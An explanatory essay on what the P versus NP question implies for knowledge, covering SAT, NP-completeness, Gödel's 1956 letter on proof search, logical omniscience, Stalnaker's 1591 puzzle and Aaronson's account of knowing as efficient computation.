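# What P versus NP implies about knowledge and its limits

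## What does P versus NP ask?

Informally, P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem can also quickly find one. It is the central open question of computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, illustrate it with Sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes seconds but filling one in can be painstaking. They write that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. Nobody has proved it either way, and on 3 December 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranked it as the biggest open problem in all of mathematics in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*.

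Philosophers and computer scientists have based several arguments about knowledge and rational belief on this question. These arguments share a small technical vocabulary, and one puzzle about logical formulas is enough to explain nearly all of it.

### A formula and the cost of trying everything

The puzzle is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula of propositional logic joins variables, each of which is either true or false, by means of "and", "or" and "not". Here is one with four variables, which Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, uses with different letters in the official statement of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer:

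(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Checking one assignment is easy. If a and b are true and c and d are false, the first bracket holds because a is true, the second because b is true, the third because a is true, and the fourth because c is false. So the formula is satisfiable. Making all four variables true would not work, because the last bracket holds only if at least one of a, c and d is false.

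This particular formula is an *instance* of SAT, and SAT itself, the infinite family of all such questions, is a *problem*. Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of problems rather than single instances, because for any one formula, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" quickly gives the right answer. Difficulty arises only when one method has to work for every instance.

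Such a method is an *algorithm*, a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow. Its *running time* is the number of elementary steps it takes, written as a function of n, the length of the input. Complexity theorists normally count the worst case, the largest number of steps on any input of that length. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of finding the factors of a number by trying every smaller number as a divisor. The input is a numeral, and a binary numeral of only 60 digits can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so a short input can require a huge number of divisions.

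The obvious algorithm for SAT is exhaustive search, which tries every assignment. The formula above has four variables, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments, and nine of them satisfy it. Each further variable doubles the number. With 100 variables there are 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a trillion assignments a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all, roughly three times the age of the universe. Checking one assignment is still fast. If the formula has 100 variables and 400 brackets of three, the checker looks up at most 1,200 truth values.

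The contrast between these two costs is the contrast between polynomial and exponential growth. A running time is *polynomial* if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds it; it is *exponential* if n stands in the exponent, as in 2^n. At a trillion steps a second the difference looks like this:

| Input length n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 1 nanosecond |
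| 50 | 2.5 nanoseconds | 0.13 microseconds | 19 minutes |
| 100 | 10 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond | 40 billion years |
| 200 | 40 nanoseconds | 8 microseconds | 5 × 10^40 years |

Forty billion years is only the time exhaustive search would take, though, and nobody has proved that SAT has no fast method. Faster methods than exhaustive search do exist. For 3-SAT, in which no bracket has more than three entries, the consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm from 1985 whose running time grows like 1.618^n. Leaving aside a factor for the length of the formula, that cuts the 40 billion years for 100 variables to about 25. This running time is still exponential, and many theorists had long conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT must take exponential time. That conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. Anthropic's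 *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time falls below any bound with a fixed fraction of n in the exponent, such as 2^(n/10) or 2^(n/1000), once n is large enough. OpenAI published a proof of the same kind in the same week.

Neither result settles P versus NP, because the new running times lie between polynomial and exponential. They also don't help anyone solve an actual formula. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that any computer could store.

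### P, NP and certificates

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is whether two numbers share a common factor, since Euclid's method needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Theorists draw the line at polynomial time partly because they consider it a fair mark of what is feasible (the Cobham–Edmonds thesis), and partly because P stays the same across different designs of computer. These designs can simulate one another with the running time roughly squared or cubed, and the square or cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

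NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have a short *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a checker can verify in polynomial time. For SAT the certificate is a satisfying assignment. For the question whether a Facebook network contains 300 people who are all friends with one another, which is Fortnow's example, it is the list of the 300. Stephen Cook gives the exact definition. A problem is in NP if there are a fixed number k and a polynomial-time checking procedure R such that, for every instance w,

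w is a yes instance if and only if there is some y, of length at most |w|^k, for which R(w, y) holds,

where |w| is the length of w. The "if and only if" does two jobs. Every yes instance has at least one certificate that passes the check, and a no instance has none, so that no forged evidence can get through. The definition contains no promise about how long it takes to find y.

"NP" stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "not polynomial", as people often assume. The name comes from an older definition that uses an imaginary machine that can follow many branches of a computation and accepts if any branch succeeds. NP includes every problem in P, because a checker that can solve the instance by itself may ignore the certificate. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that some problems provably need more than polynomial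 time, but nobody has shown that any problem in NP does. Perfect play in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the number of moves, provably needs more than polynomial time. Proving the same of even one NP problem would prove P ≠ NP.

So the formal question is short: are P and NP the same class?

### Why one fast algorithm would be enough

A fast algorithm for SAT alone would be enough to prove P = NP, because every problem in NP has a *reduction* to SAT. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer.

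Suppose we want to colour a map with red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries match. We can translate this problem into a formula. Each country gets three variables, "this country is red", "this country is green" and "this country is blue", and one bracket requiring at least one of them to be true. Each border gets three brackets, one per colour, requiring that the two neighbours not both have that colour. A map with ten countries and twenty borders becomes a formula with 30 variables and 70 brackets. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the map has a proper colouring, and a satisfying assignment gives one. A fast method for solving SAT would therefore also let us colour maps quickly.

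Stephen Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) showed that every problem in NP translates in this way. The proof shows how to turn a checking procedure into a formula. The checker runs for a polynomial number of steps, so a table of polynomial size can record what each cell of memory holds, which cell the machine is reading, and what state the machine is in at every step. Cook gave every possible entry in the table its own variable. Some of the brackets force the start of the table to match the instance, others force each step to follow from the previous one by the machine's rules, and others require the run to end in acceptance. An assignment that satisfies the formula therefore describes a successful check, including the certificate, so if no certificate exists, no assignment satisfies the formula.

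A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. SAT and 3-SAT are NP-complete. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-hard but not strictly in NP, because NP contains only yes-or-no problems. Leonid Levin, working independently of Cook, developed a similar notion and gave six examples, including SAT. In 1972 Richard Karp used Cook's theorem to show that 20 more problems from ordinary mathematics and industry were NP-complete. Fortnow now puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands.

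A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would put all of NP in P. Suppose translating a problem into SAT takes n² steps on an input of length n, and someone finds an algorithm that solves SAT in cubic time. A machine writes at most one symbol per step, so the translated formula has length at most n², and solving it takes at most (n²)³ = n^6 steps. The total is still polynomial, as it would be for any other pair of powers. So if one NP-complete problem lies outside P, all of them do.

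Cook's theorem shows how hard problems are relative to one another, but not how hard any of them is in absolute terms. Cook acknowledged this in the 1971 paper, which gives no lower bound on the time SAT requires. Cook only conjectured that no polynomial-time method exists, and thought the conjecture "worth spending considerable effort trying to prove". The conjecture concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the success of SAT solvers, programs that quickly solve many of the formulas engineers meet.

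### The missing certificate for "no"

The definition of NP requires short evidence for yes answers but not for no answers. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) gives a formula equivalent to four conditions on the variables x, y and z: at least one is true, at least one is false, x equals y, and y equals z. No assignment meets all four. One way to prove this is to list all eight assignments and show where each fails. For 100 variables, that list would have 2^100 lines, too many for anyone to write or read.

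This small case has a shortcut, because the last two demands make all three variables equal, which contradicts the first two. Many unsatisfiable formulas have a short refutation of this sort. Every satisfiable formula has a short proof, namely a satisfying assignment, but nobody has found a proof system that gives every unsatisfiable formula a short refutation.

The class *coNP* contains the problems whose no answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. (It is not the class of problems outside NP.) Deciding whether a formula is *un*satisfiable is such a problem, since a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Cook and Reckhow proved, in effect, that if every unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate of its unsatisfiability, then every problem in NP would have short certificates for its no answers, and NP and coNP would be the same class. This is because every problem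 in NP reduces to satisfiability. For example, a reduction translates a map that three colours cannot colour into an unsatisfiable formula, so a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable would also certify that the map has no three-colouring.

Most theorists conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because a checker could run the fast algorithm to confirm either answer without a certificate. But no one has shown that NP = coNP would imply P = NP. Aaronson notes that every unsatisfiable formula could have a short refutation even if refutations are intractable to find. So P ≠ NP alone does not justify assuming that some unsatisfiable formulas lack short refutations.

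Engineers use SAT to test whether a set of specifications is consistent, and the same question applies to a person's beliefs, written as one long formula. One assignment that makes the formula true is enough to show that the beliefs can all be true together. If they cannot, there may be no comparably short proof of that.

Certificates also show what is wrong with a second common error, that factoring large numbers is NP-complete. As a yes-or-no problem, factoring asks whether a number N has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than k. For N = 91 and k = 10, the answer is yes, and 7 is the certificate. For k = 6, the answer is no, and the certificate is the factorization 91 = 7 × 13, since both factors are prime and greater than 6. A computer can quickly verify that a number is prime, so factoring has short certificates for both answers in general. If such a problem were NP-complete, every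 problem in NP would also have short certificates for its no answers, and NP would equal coNP. Theorists therefore doubt that factoring is NP-complete, even though nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for it on an ordinary computer and much of the internet's cryptography relies on it being hard. A proof of P ≠ NP could leave the difficulty of factoring undecided.

### Recognising an answer and finding one

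P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems, but for NP-complete problems, a fast way to get the yes-or-no answer also gives a fast way to find a solution. Suppose a fast program can determine only whether a formula is satisfiable. To find a satisfying assignment, we can set the first variable to true and run the program on the remaining formula. If the answer is yes, we keep that setting, and if it is no, we switch the variable to false. We then repeat this for each remaining variable. For a satisfiable formula of 100 variables, this takes 100 runs. So if P = NP, whenever we can recognise a solution in polynomial time, we can also find one in polynomial time, if one exists.

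This question matters to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A person who wonders whether a formula is satisfiable already has all the evidence. The formula's meaning is clear and what is written on the page settles the answer, so no experiment or testimony would help. The person still has to compute the answer. Alan Turing called it a fallacy to assume that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it", and Aaronson placed the remark at the head of the 2011 essay. P versus NP makes the remark precise by separating two abilities that talk of "being in a position to know" tends to treat as one, which are recognizing a right answer when someone presents it and finding that answer.

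Aaronson's 2011 analogy for P = NP is a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. In his 2017 survey, he more carefully limits the point to creations whose merit a computer program can quickly verify, which may exclude symphonies. Anyone can write down certain numbers of about 400 digits that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody could currently factor with any available equipment. That alone does not show a fundamental limit on what people can know, since someone may find a better algorithm. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for factoring and every other problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve SAT or any other NP-complete problem in polynomial time in the worst case.

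## What would P = NP do for the search for proofs?

Finding a mathematical proof is the same kind of search as finding a satisfying assignment. In a formal system, a proof is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check each line, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding proofs. The logician Kurt Gödel asked how fast such a method could be in a 1956 letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, fifteen years before Cook published his theorem. Von Neumann, a mathematician, was dying of cancer when the letter arrived, and nobody knows whether he answered it, according to Sipser (1992) in *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question*. The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, regards its question as arguably the first formulation of P versus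 NP.

### A decision problem with a length limit

Gödel's question was a variation on an older one. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given mathematical statement is true. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can even decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A computer can search for a proof by checking every string of symbols in order of length. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and there is no general method for deciding when to give up.

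Gödel added a length to the question by asking whether a formula F has a proof n symbols long. An algorithm can always settle this by checking every string of that length, since there are only finitely many. But the time this takes grows exponentially with n because the number of strings does, just as the number of assignments in SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Hilbert's problem is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The length-limited problem is decidable, and the open question is whether it is *intractable*, meaning that every algorithm for it takes too long. No algorithm can calculate a length limit n large enough to allow a proof of every theorem of a given size. If one could, we could solve Hilbert's problem by searching all proofs up to that length, which Church and Turing proved impossible.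 So for any computable rule that predicts proof length from the statement, some theorem's shortest proof is longer than the rule predicts, even if P = NP.

The length-limited problem is in NP because the proof itself is the certificate. Theorists write n as n strokes so that it counts towards the length of the input. Otherwise a question a few characters long could have a certificate of a trillion symbols. The problem is also NP-hard, because SAT reduces to it. A formula with variables a, b, c and d becomes the statement "there are truth values a, b, c and d that make this formula true". If the formula is satisfiable, the statement has a short proof, which gives a satisfying assignment and evaluates each bracket. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the statement is false, and a sound system, which proves only truths, contains no proof of it at any length. A fast method for the length-limited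 problem would therefore also solve SAT quickly.

Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if P = NP. If P = NP, a computer could also find the proofs in polynomial time, building each one symbol by symbol, just as it could build a satisfying assignment variable by variable.

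### What Gödel expected

Gödel wrote φ(n) for the number of steps that the best possible machine needs, in the hardest case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. He stated in the letter, without proof, that φ(n) is at least kn for some constant k. Buss proved this in 1995 and sketches the proof in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021). Suppose some machine M solves the problem in fewer than δn steps, where δ is a small fixed fraction. Let F be a formula expressing that M does not accept F within δn steps. If M accepted F, then F would be false but provable, which cannot happen in a sound logic. So M does not accept F, which makes F true. But then a proof of F can record M's run, and Buss shows how to fit that record into n symbols. M should therefore have accepted F, which contradicts the supposition.

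Gödel and Turing had used the same kind of self-reference in the 1930s. Here it yields very little, because it cannot rule out a machine that takes n² steps, whose record would not fit into n symbols. Sipser complains that self-reference is "a contrived phenomenon which never appears spontaneously" and so reveals nothing about what makes the interesting cases hard, but says a proof of P ≠ NP might reveal more.

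Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows as slowely as kn or kn², because the undecidability proof shows only that it grows at least as fast as kn, and because other problems allow similar savings over trial and error. The number of strings to try, N, grows exponentially with n, so a running time proportional to n is roughly proportional to log N. Gödel's example was the quadratic residue problem, which asks whether some square leaves the remainder a when divided by a prime p. For a = 2 and p = 7 the answer is yes, because 3² = 9 leaves 2. Trial and error would mean testing up to about p/2 numbers, but the law of quadratic reciprocity gives the answer in roughly log p steps. For a 60-digit prime, that is a few hundred divisions instead of some 10^59 trials.

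Gödel wrote that if proof search allowed a similar saving, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's intellectual work on yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. One would run the machine on a statement and on its negation, with n so large that if it found nothing there would be no point in thinking further. A statement with no proof of a trillion symbols or fewer, for example, has no proof that a person could read. Aaronson concludes that in such a world Hilbert's dream would have prevailed "for all practical purposes", despite the undecidability results.

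Buss argues against Gödel's optimism. He holds that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a statement has a proof of moderate length. He concludes that no machine can reliably decide this in time kn or kn² with a modest k. The conclusion follows from his premises, but the first premise assumes most of what is in dispute. Mathematicians have had difficulty finding proofs with the methods available to them, and Gödel was asking whether a much better method exists.

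### How fast, and how long a proof

P = NP alone would not be enough for Gödel's machine, because Gödel asked for a search that takes about n or n² steps, where n is the length of the proof, and P allows any fixed power of n. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills about 200 pages. Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, guesses that a fully formal version might fill 20,000, which a simple program could check in a second. At 3,000 symbols a page, n is 60 million. On a machine that performs a trillion steps a second, a search that took n² steps would find the proof in an hour, one that took n³ steps would need almost 7,000 years, and one that took n^6 steps would need about 10^27 years. A large constant in front of the power would also make the search too slow.

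A proof of P = NP might not supply the algorithm. Aaronson points out that some proofs in graph theory show that a fast algorithm exists without showing how to write it down, and that the computer scientist Donald Knuth has speculated that P = NP will be proved this way. Leonid Levin's procedure gets around this by running every possible program in parallel, giving each more and more steps, checking whatever they output, and stopping at the first valid solution. Anyone could write it today, and if P = NP it already finds solutions, where they exist, in polynomial time. But if the fast program is a thousand bits long, the procedure may have to start some 2^1000 others first.

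If the machine finds no proof of a claim, the claim may still be true. It may have a proof longer than the limit set for the search, or no proof at all. Wigderson illustrates NP-completeness with the problem of packing suitcases into the trunk of a car, into which one can translate the search for a proof of any mathematical claim. He goes too far when he writes that the claim is false if no packing exists. The translation has to include a limit on the proof's length, so a missing packing shows only that the claim has no proof within that limit.

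Some short true statements have only enormous proofs. For a formal system T and a number n, consider the statement that T contains no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. It takes only a few lines to write down, even when n is huge. If T is one of the usual systems of arithmetic and is consistent, the statement is true and T proves it. But Buss reports a result of Pavel Pudlák's that every proof in T needs at least about n/(log n)² symbols. For n = 10^100 that is about 10^95 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no search algorithm could write the proof out.

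A stronger system that proves outright that T is consistent proves all of these statements in a few lines, because "no contradiction at all" implies "no contradiction within n symbols". Gödel announced a more general result without proof in 1936. Each step up in the order of arithmetic, from numbers to sets of numbers, then to sets of those sets, and so on, gives some theorems proofs so much shorter that no computable function bounds the reduction. Others later proved this for length in symbols. The letter's one exception, the choice of axioms, was a large one, because the axioms determine which theorems have short proofs. Gödel's machine would search only within axioms that somebody had already chosen.

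### Theories and symphonies

Wigderson extends the claim beyond mathematics. In his view, people can efficiently recognise a solution to most of the questions they seriously study, once somebody has found one. If P = NP, short programs would then generate proofs, turn engineering constraints into designs, and turn data and modelling restrictions into theories. Wigderson, who lists the essay as "a very informal draft", calls this a utopia and suggests, "pushing our luck a bit", that it might include the arts. Aaronson's symphony analogy makes a similar point.

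The claim holds in a given field only if the test of success in that field is a program, because Cook's reduction to SAT works on the steps of the checking program. We cannot apply the reduction to a test that we can use but cannot write down. Suppose a critic has a single masterpiece in mind, which we can encode in 100 bits, and answers only "yes" or "no" to each piece we play. Finding the masterpiece may take 2^100 performances, and P = NP would not reduce that number. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay made this idea rigorous in 1975. They studied programs that can call an *oracle*, a subroutine that returns answers without revealing how it works, and Sipser recounts that with some oracles P and NP provably differ.

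Proofs pass this test easily, because programs that check them already exist. But these programs only check that a proof is valid. There is no program for recognising a proof that explains why a theorem is true, though someone who wants one could at least ask for the shortest proof.

Scientific theories partly meet the condition that a computer can check them efficiently. Wigderson argues that scientists can usually specify the kind of model they want, such as a system of differential equations, and that a program can then test whether a given model fits the data. His main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which was about to start work when he wrote. It would produce billions of collisions a second, fewer than one in a million of them informative, so physicists had to write software that decided immediately which to keep. Wigderson calls that software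 an efficient recognition device for new knowledge.

Searching for a compact theory of existing data is in NP if we limit the theory's length and running time. Aaronson gives the example of a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. Nobody would look for it by brute force, but if P = NP with a practical algorithm, someone could seriously try. Such a program might have to encode much of what we mean by intelligence. But this search only finds a theory that fits the data already collected. Several theories may fit equally well, and physicists would still have to build the next accelerator to decide between them. Similarly, the search can't run a clinical trial, so to find the new drugs on Wigderson's list, it would need a model of the human body good enough to replace one.

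Symphonies are the hardest case, because nobody has a program that recognises great music. Wigderson suggests that a listener's satisfaction may come from some efficient and highly individual process of evaluation, and he takes the brain to be an efficient computing device. If he is right on both points, such a program exists in principle. In the 2017 survey, Aaronson says that P = NP would only reduce composing at Mozart's level to the "seemingly easier problem" of writing a program that recognises great art. P = NP might help with that too, for example by letting us train a neural network to reproduce the recorded preferences of hundreds of experts. How well the network would do is an empirical question, and perhaps nobody could write an efficient program that recognises great art. The fast search would return whatever scored highest, so it would exploit any faults in the network.

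Wigderson anticipates much of this, and replies that people have often not formalised their tests because they had no reason to. P = NP would give them a very strong reason. Wigderson argues that formalising the tests for even a tiny fraction of problems would bring a revolution. That seems right, provided the algorithm is fast in practice.

### If P ≠ NP

Wigderson also writes that if P ≠ NP, scientists, engineers and mathematicians need not look for new jobs, because knowledge will keep growing slowly and will depend on new creative ideas. This does not follow, because, as Aaronson points out, P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers, and a machine would need only better imperfect heuristics than ours to outdo us. In October 2026 an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.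 The model did this without a polynomial-time method for finding proofs.

Wigderson wrote that people doubt P = NP because they cannot believe that a simple mechanical device could make the leaps of a Wiles. In *Opinion 76* (2006), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger objected to the phrase "simple mechanical devices", since even the computers of the time were not that simple. A blog post, *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006), agreed with Zeilberger that algorithms can emulate human creativity and will eventually surpass it, but argued that he had missed the point, which is that creating something good seems to take far more effort than appreciating it, for people and algorithms alike. On this reading, P ≠ NP is about the gap between these two tasks, which would remain even if machines did all the mathematics.

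P ≠ NP also would not put any particular theorem out of reach. Every theorem that has a proof also has a fast program that finds it, because a program can simply contain the proof and print it. P ≠ NP would rule out a single polynomial-time program that finds every short proof. Each fast program would fail to find infinitely many, because if it failed on only finitely many, we could add those to it as a list and have a program that finds them all. But different programs could fail on different proofs. To show that a particular theorem is out of reach, one would have to show that it has no short proof, as Pudlák did for the statements about consistency, and even that result holds only for a given set of axioms.

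## When does a person count as knowing an answer?

A mathematician who knows the axioms has everything needed to prove the theorems that follow from them. In the standard formal theory of knowledge, they also know all of those theorems, including the ones nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. It comes from two assumptions that seem reasonable.

### How an agent becomes omniscient

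The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded the modern logic of knowledge in 1962. In Hintikka's theory, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that is compatible with the agent's information. Write K A for "the agent knows that A". Nearly every logic in this tradition has two principles, as Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, explain:

- Distribution: if the agent knows that A implies B, and knows A, then the agent knows B. In symbols, K(A → B) → (K A → K B).
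- Necessitation: if the logic proves A, then the agent knows A.

Suppose that B follows from A, so that the logic proves A → B. By necessitation, the agent knows that A implies B. If the agent also knows A, then by distribution the agent knows B. This argument holds however long the proof is. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force a draw. The same reasoning implies that anyone who knows the rules knows which of these is true, but in fact nobody knows this.

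Hintikka noticed this consequence. Dropping one of the principles doesn't help much. Distribution requires only that the agent can infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B", and an agent who can't do that is hardly rational. But a long proof is made of such steps, so an agent who can always take one more can finish any proof. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that no yes-or-no rule about which inferences an agent makes will produce an agent who is both rational and limited.

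Many adults know how to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, and no one knows how to do so at chess, though in both games the rules determine the best play. In Hintikka's logic of knowledge, everybody knows both strategies. An agent's knowledge can instead be defined as a list of sentences that includes the tic-tac-toe strategy and omits the chess one, but this records the difference without explaining it. Aaronson objects to the list for the same reason, and wants an account that allows for "people learning new things without leaving their armchairs".

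### The factors of 1591

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker found a case that is awkward even for a theory of knowledge that limits how much effort a person can spend finding an answer. A person asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 may quickly say yes, because (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. The same person may have no answer when asked for the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content. (Strictly, the second also requires that 43 and 37 be prime, but that takes only a moment to check.) If we count information as accessible when a person can produce it within ten seconds, the same information is accessible in response to the first question but not the second. Stalnaker asks, "Do you know what the prime factors of 1591 are or not?" A theory of knowledge should have an answer even when nobody is asking the person anything.

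In the vocabulary of NP, the factors 43 and 37 are a certificate, which the question about 43 × 37 supplies and the question about prime factors leaves the person to find. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while the fastest known way to factor an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. The gap is small for 1591, since someone who tries dividing it by each prime in order will find a factor at the twelfth prime, 37. It becomes enormous for numbers with hundreds of digits.

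Philosophers have explained, without mentioning running times, how a person can have a product but lack its factors. Stalnaker suggested that ignorance in mathematics is ignorance about which sentences express truths, and that a mind may consist of fragments that don't share everything they contain. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop the second idea into a theory of decision in which new "obvious" logical information becomes available as a person's attention shifts. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* argues that Stalnaker's two ideas fail even in combination. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, keeps the idea about sentences but admits that it still credits people with knowing too much mathematics, and so adds a computational model of knowledge. Some addition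 of that kind seems necessary. Fragments can describe a person who has the product but lacks the factors, but they don't explain why almost nobody is able to factor large numbers but unable to multiply.

### The largest known prime

The largest known prime is 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. According to GIMPS, a volunteer project that searches for Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two), Luke Durant proved it prime on 12 October 2024, after nearly a year of tests on rented graphics processors in 17 countries. It was still first on Prime Pages' list *The Largest Known Primes* in July 2026.

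Aaronson used the record of 2011 to ask what "known" means here. It can't mean that someone has printed the digits, since most mathematicians would call a prime known if they had a short expression for it and a proof that it was prime. So perhaps those two things are enough. But then anyone can break the record at once with this definition:

p′ = the first prime larger than 2^136,279,841 − 1

There is always a prime between N and 2N, so the definition picks out exactly one number, and that number is certainly prime. One can write a program that is guaranteed to find it within a number of steps calculated in advance. Still, nobody would accept p′ as a known prime.

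The digits of the Mersenne number are easy to write down (in binary it is a row of 136,279,841 ones), and the hard part was proving it prime. For p′, which is prime by definition, the hard part would be finding the digits. Aaronson's criterion reflects this difference. We know an algorithm that takes any k and outputs the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps polynomial in the number of those digits, but we know no similarly efficient algorithm that provably outputs the first prime after 2^k − 1. Because the criterion measures time against the length of the answer, 2^(2^1000) still counts as a known power of two, though writing it out would take longer than the sun will last.

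The word "provably" matters because the obvious way to find p′, testing one number after another, may well be efficient but has not been proved so. Cramér's conjecture states that the gap between consecutive n-digit primes never exceeds about n². If it is true, the search needs only polynomial time, and Aaronson accepts that a proof would make p′ a known prime. In 2011 even the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the primes, gave only a much weaker limit of about n × 2^(n/2). *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The weaker limit therefore no longer depends on a conjecture, but it is too large to help with p′. With n counted in binary digits, Cramér's limit on the gap after the record prime is about 1.9 × 10^16,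 while the limit from the Riemann hypothesis is a number more than 20 million digits long. Cramér's conjecture apparently remains open.

Its proof would show that the criterion doesn't quite fit ordinary usage. Suppose testing one number took only n³ steps. Testing n² of them would then take up to n^5 steps, which for this n is about 5 × 10^40, or more than 10^21 years at a trillion steps a second. The criterion would still count p′ as known, but I doubt Prime Pages would list it.

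Conversely, if someone found p′ by a lucky search and proved that it was the next prime, it would be a known prime even without an efficient general method. The proof would be hard because proofs for record primes rely on factoring the number just above or just below the candidate. For a Mersenne number, the number above is a power of two, but the neighbors of p′ would probably be hard to factor.

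### Knowing how to answer

Aaronson argues that much of what we call knowledge consists of internal algorithms for answering questions, rather than a stock of true sentences. Someone who knows Spanish or the rules of bridge can answer a large, perhaps unlimited, family of questions, and Aaronson suggests adding the condition "in a reasonable amount of time". You can see at once that 83,190 isn't prime, though you have probably never thought about that number, but you may need a moment to recall that 91 isn't prime, a fact you have probably met before. A four-year-old who has never heard of commutative addition won't expect a stack of books to get taller when someone reorders it.

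This view resolves the puzzle about 1591, because a person can have a fast method for one family of questions and not for another. "Is 43 × 37 = 1591?" belongs to a family that people can answer by multiplying, while "What are the prime factors of 1591?" belongs to a family that requires factoring.

Omniscience could still return by another route. If a person can compute f and g efficiently, presumably the person can also compute f(x) + g(x), and can feed the output of one into the other. Closing a set of abilities under such rules might produce an agent who can compute anything. Alan Cobham's work of 1965 shows that it need not. Cobham wanted to define the efficiently computable functions by axioms, with no mention of machines or running times. In the version that Aaronson gives, one starts with constants, addition, multiplication, and a few operations on binary digits, such as reading or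 flipping one of them. A further starting function, the "smash" function, turns a number with n binary digits into one with about n². One may then build new functions in three ways:

- Pairing: compute two functions and keep both results.
- Composition: apply one function to the output of another.
- Bounded recursion: apply a function f to x about log₂ k times, for any number k that one can already compute, provided that f never gives an output longer than its input.

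The proviso on recursion keeps numbers from growing too long. Squaring a number doubles its length, so squaring an n-digit number n times would produce one with about n × 2^n digits, too many to write down in polynomial time. The smash function does lengthen numbers, from n digits to n² and then to n⁴, but the definition of any one function uses it a fixed number of times. Composition is safe because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. The functions built this way are exactly those that a computer can compute in polynomial time. Daniel Leivant, and Stephen Bellantoni with Stephen Cook, later found axioms for the same class that don't include the smash function or the proviso, which suggests that the class is a natural one.

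An agent that can combine its abilities freely still can't do everything. No combination of them lets it play perfect chess on an n × n board, which provably takes more than polynomial time. Factoring and SAT are beyond it only if they have no polynomial-time algorithms. If P = NP, the agent can do both.

Aaronson's slogan is "fight omniscience with infinity". He argues that a closure under finitely many rules must miss some functions on the natural numbers, because it contains only countably many and there are uncountably many. Countability alone isn't enough to avoid omniscience, since the functions that Turing machines can compute are also countable, and they include factoring and perfect chess. It helps that each function in Cobham's closure has a definition of fixed size that must work for inputs of every size, whereas in Hintikka's logic the chain of inferences can grow with the question.

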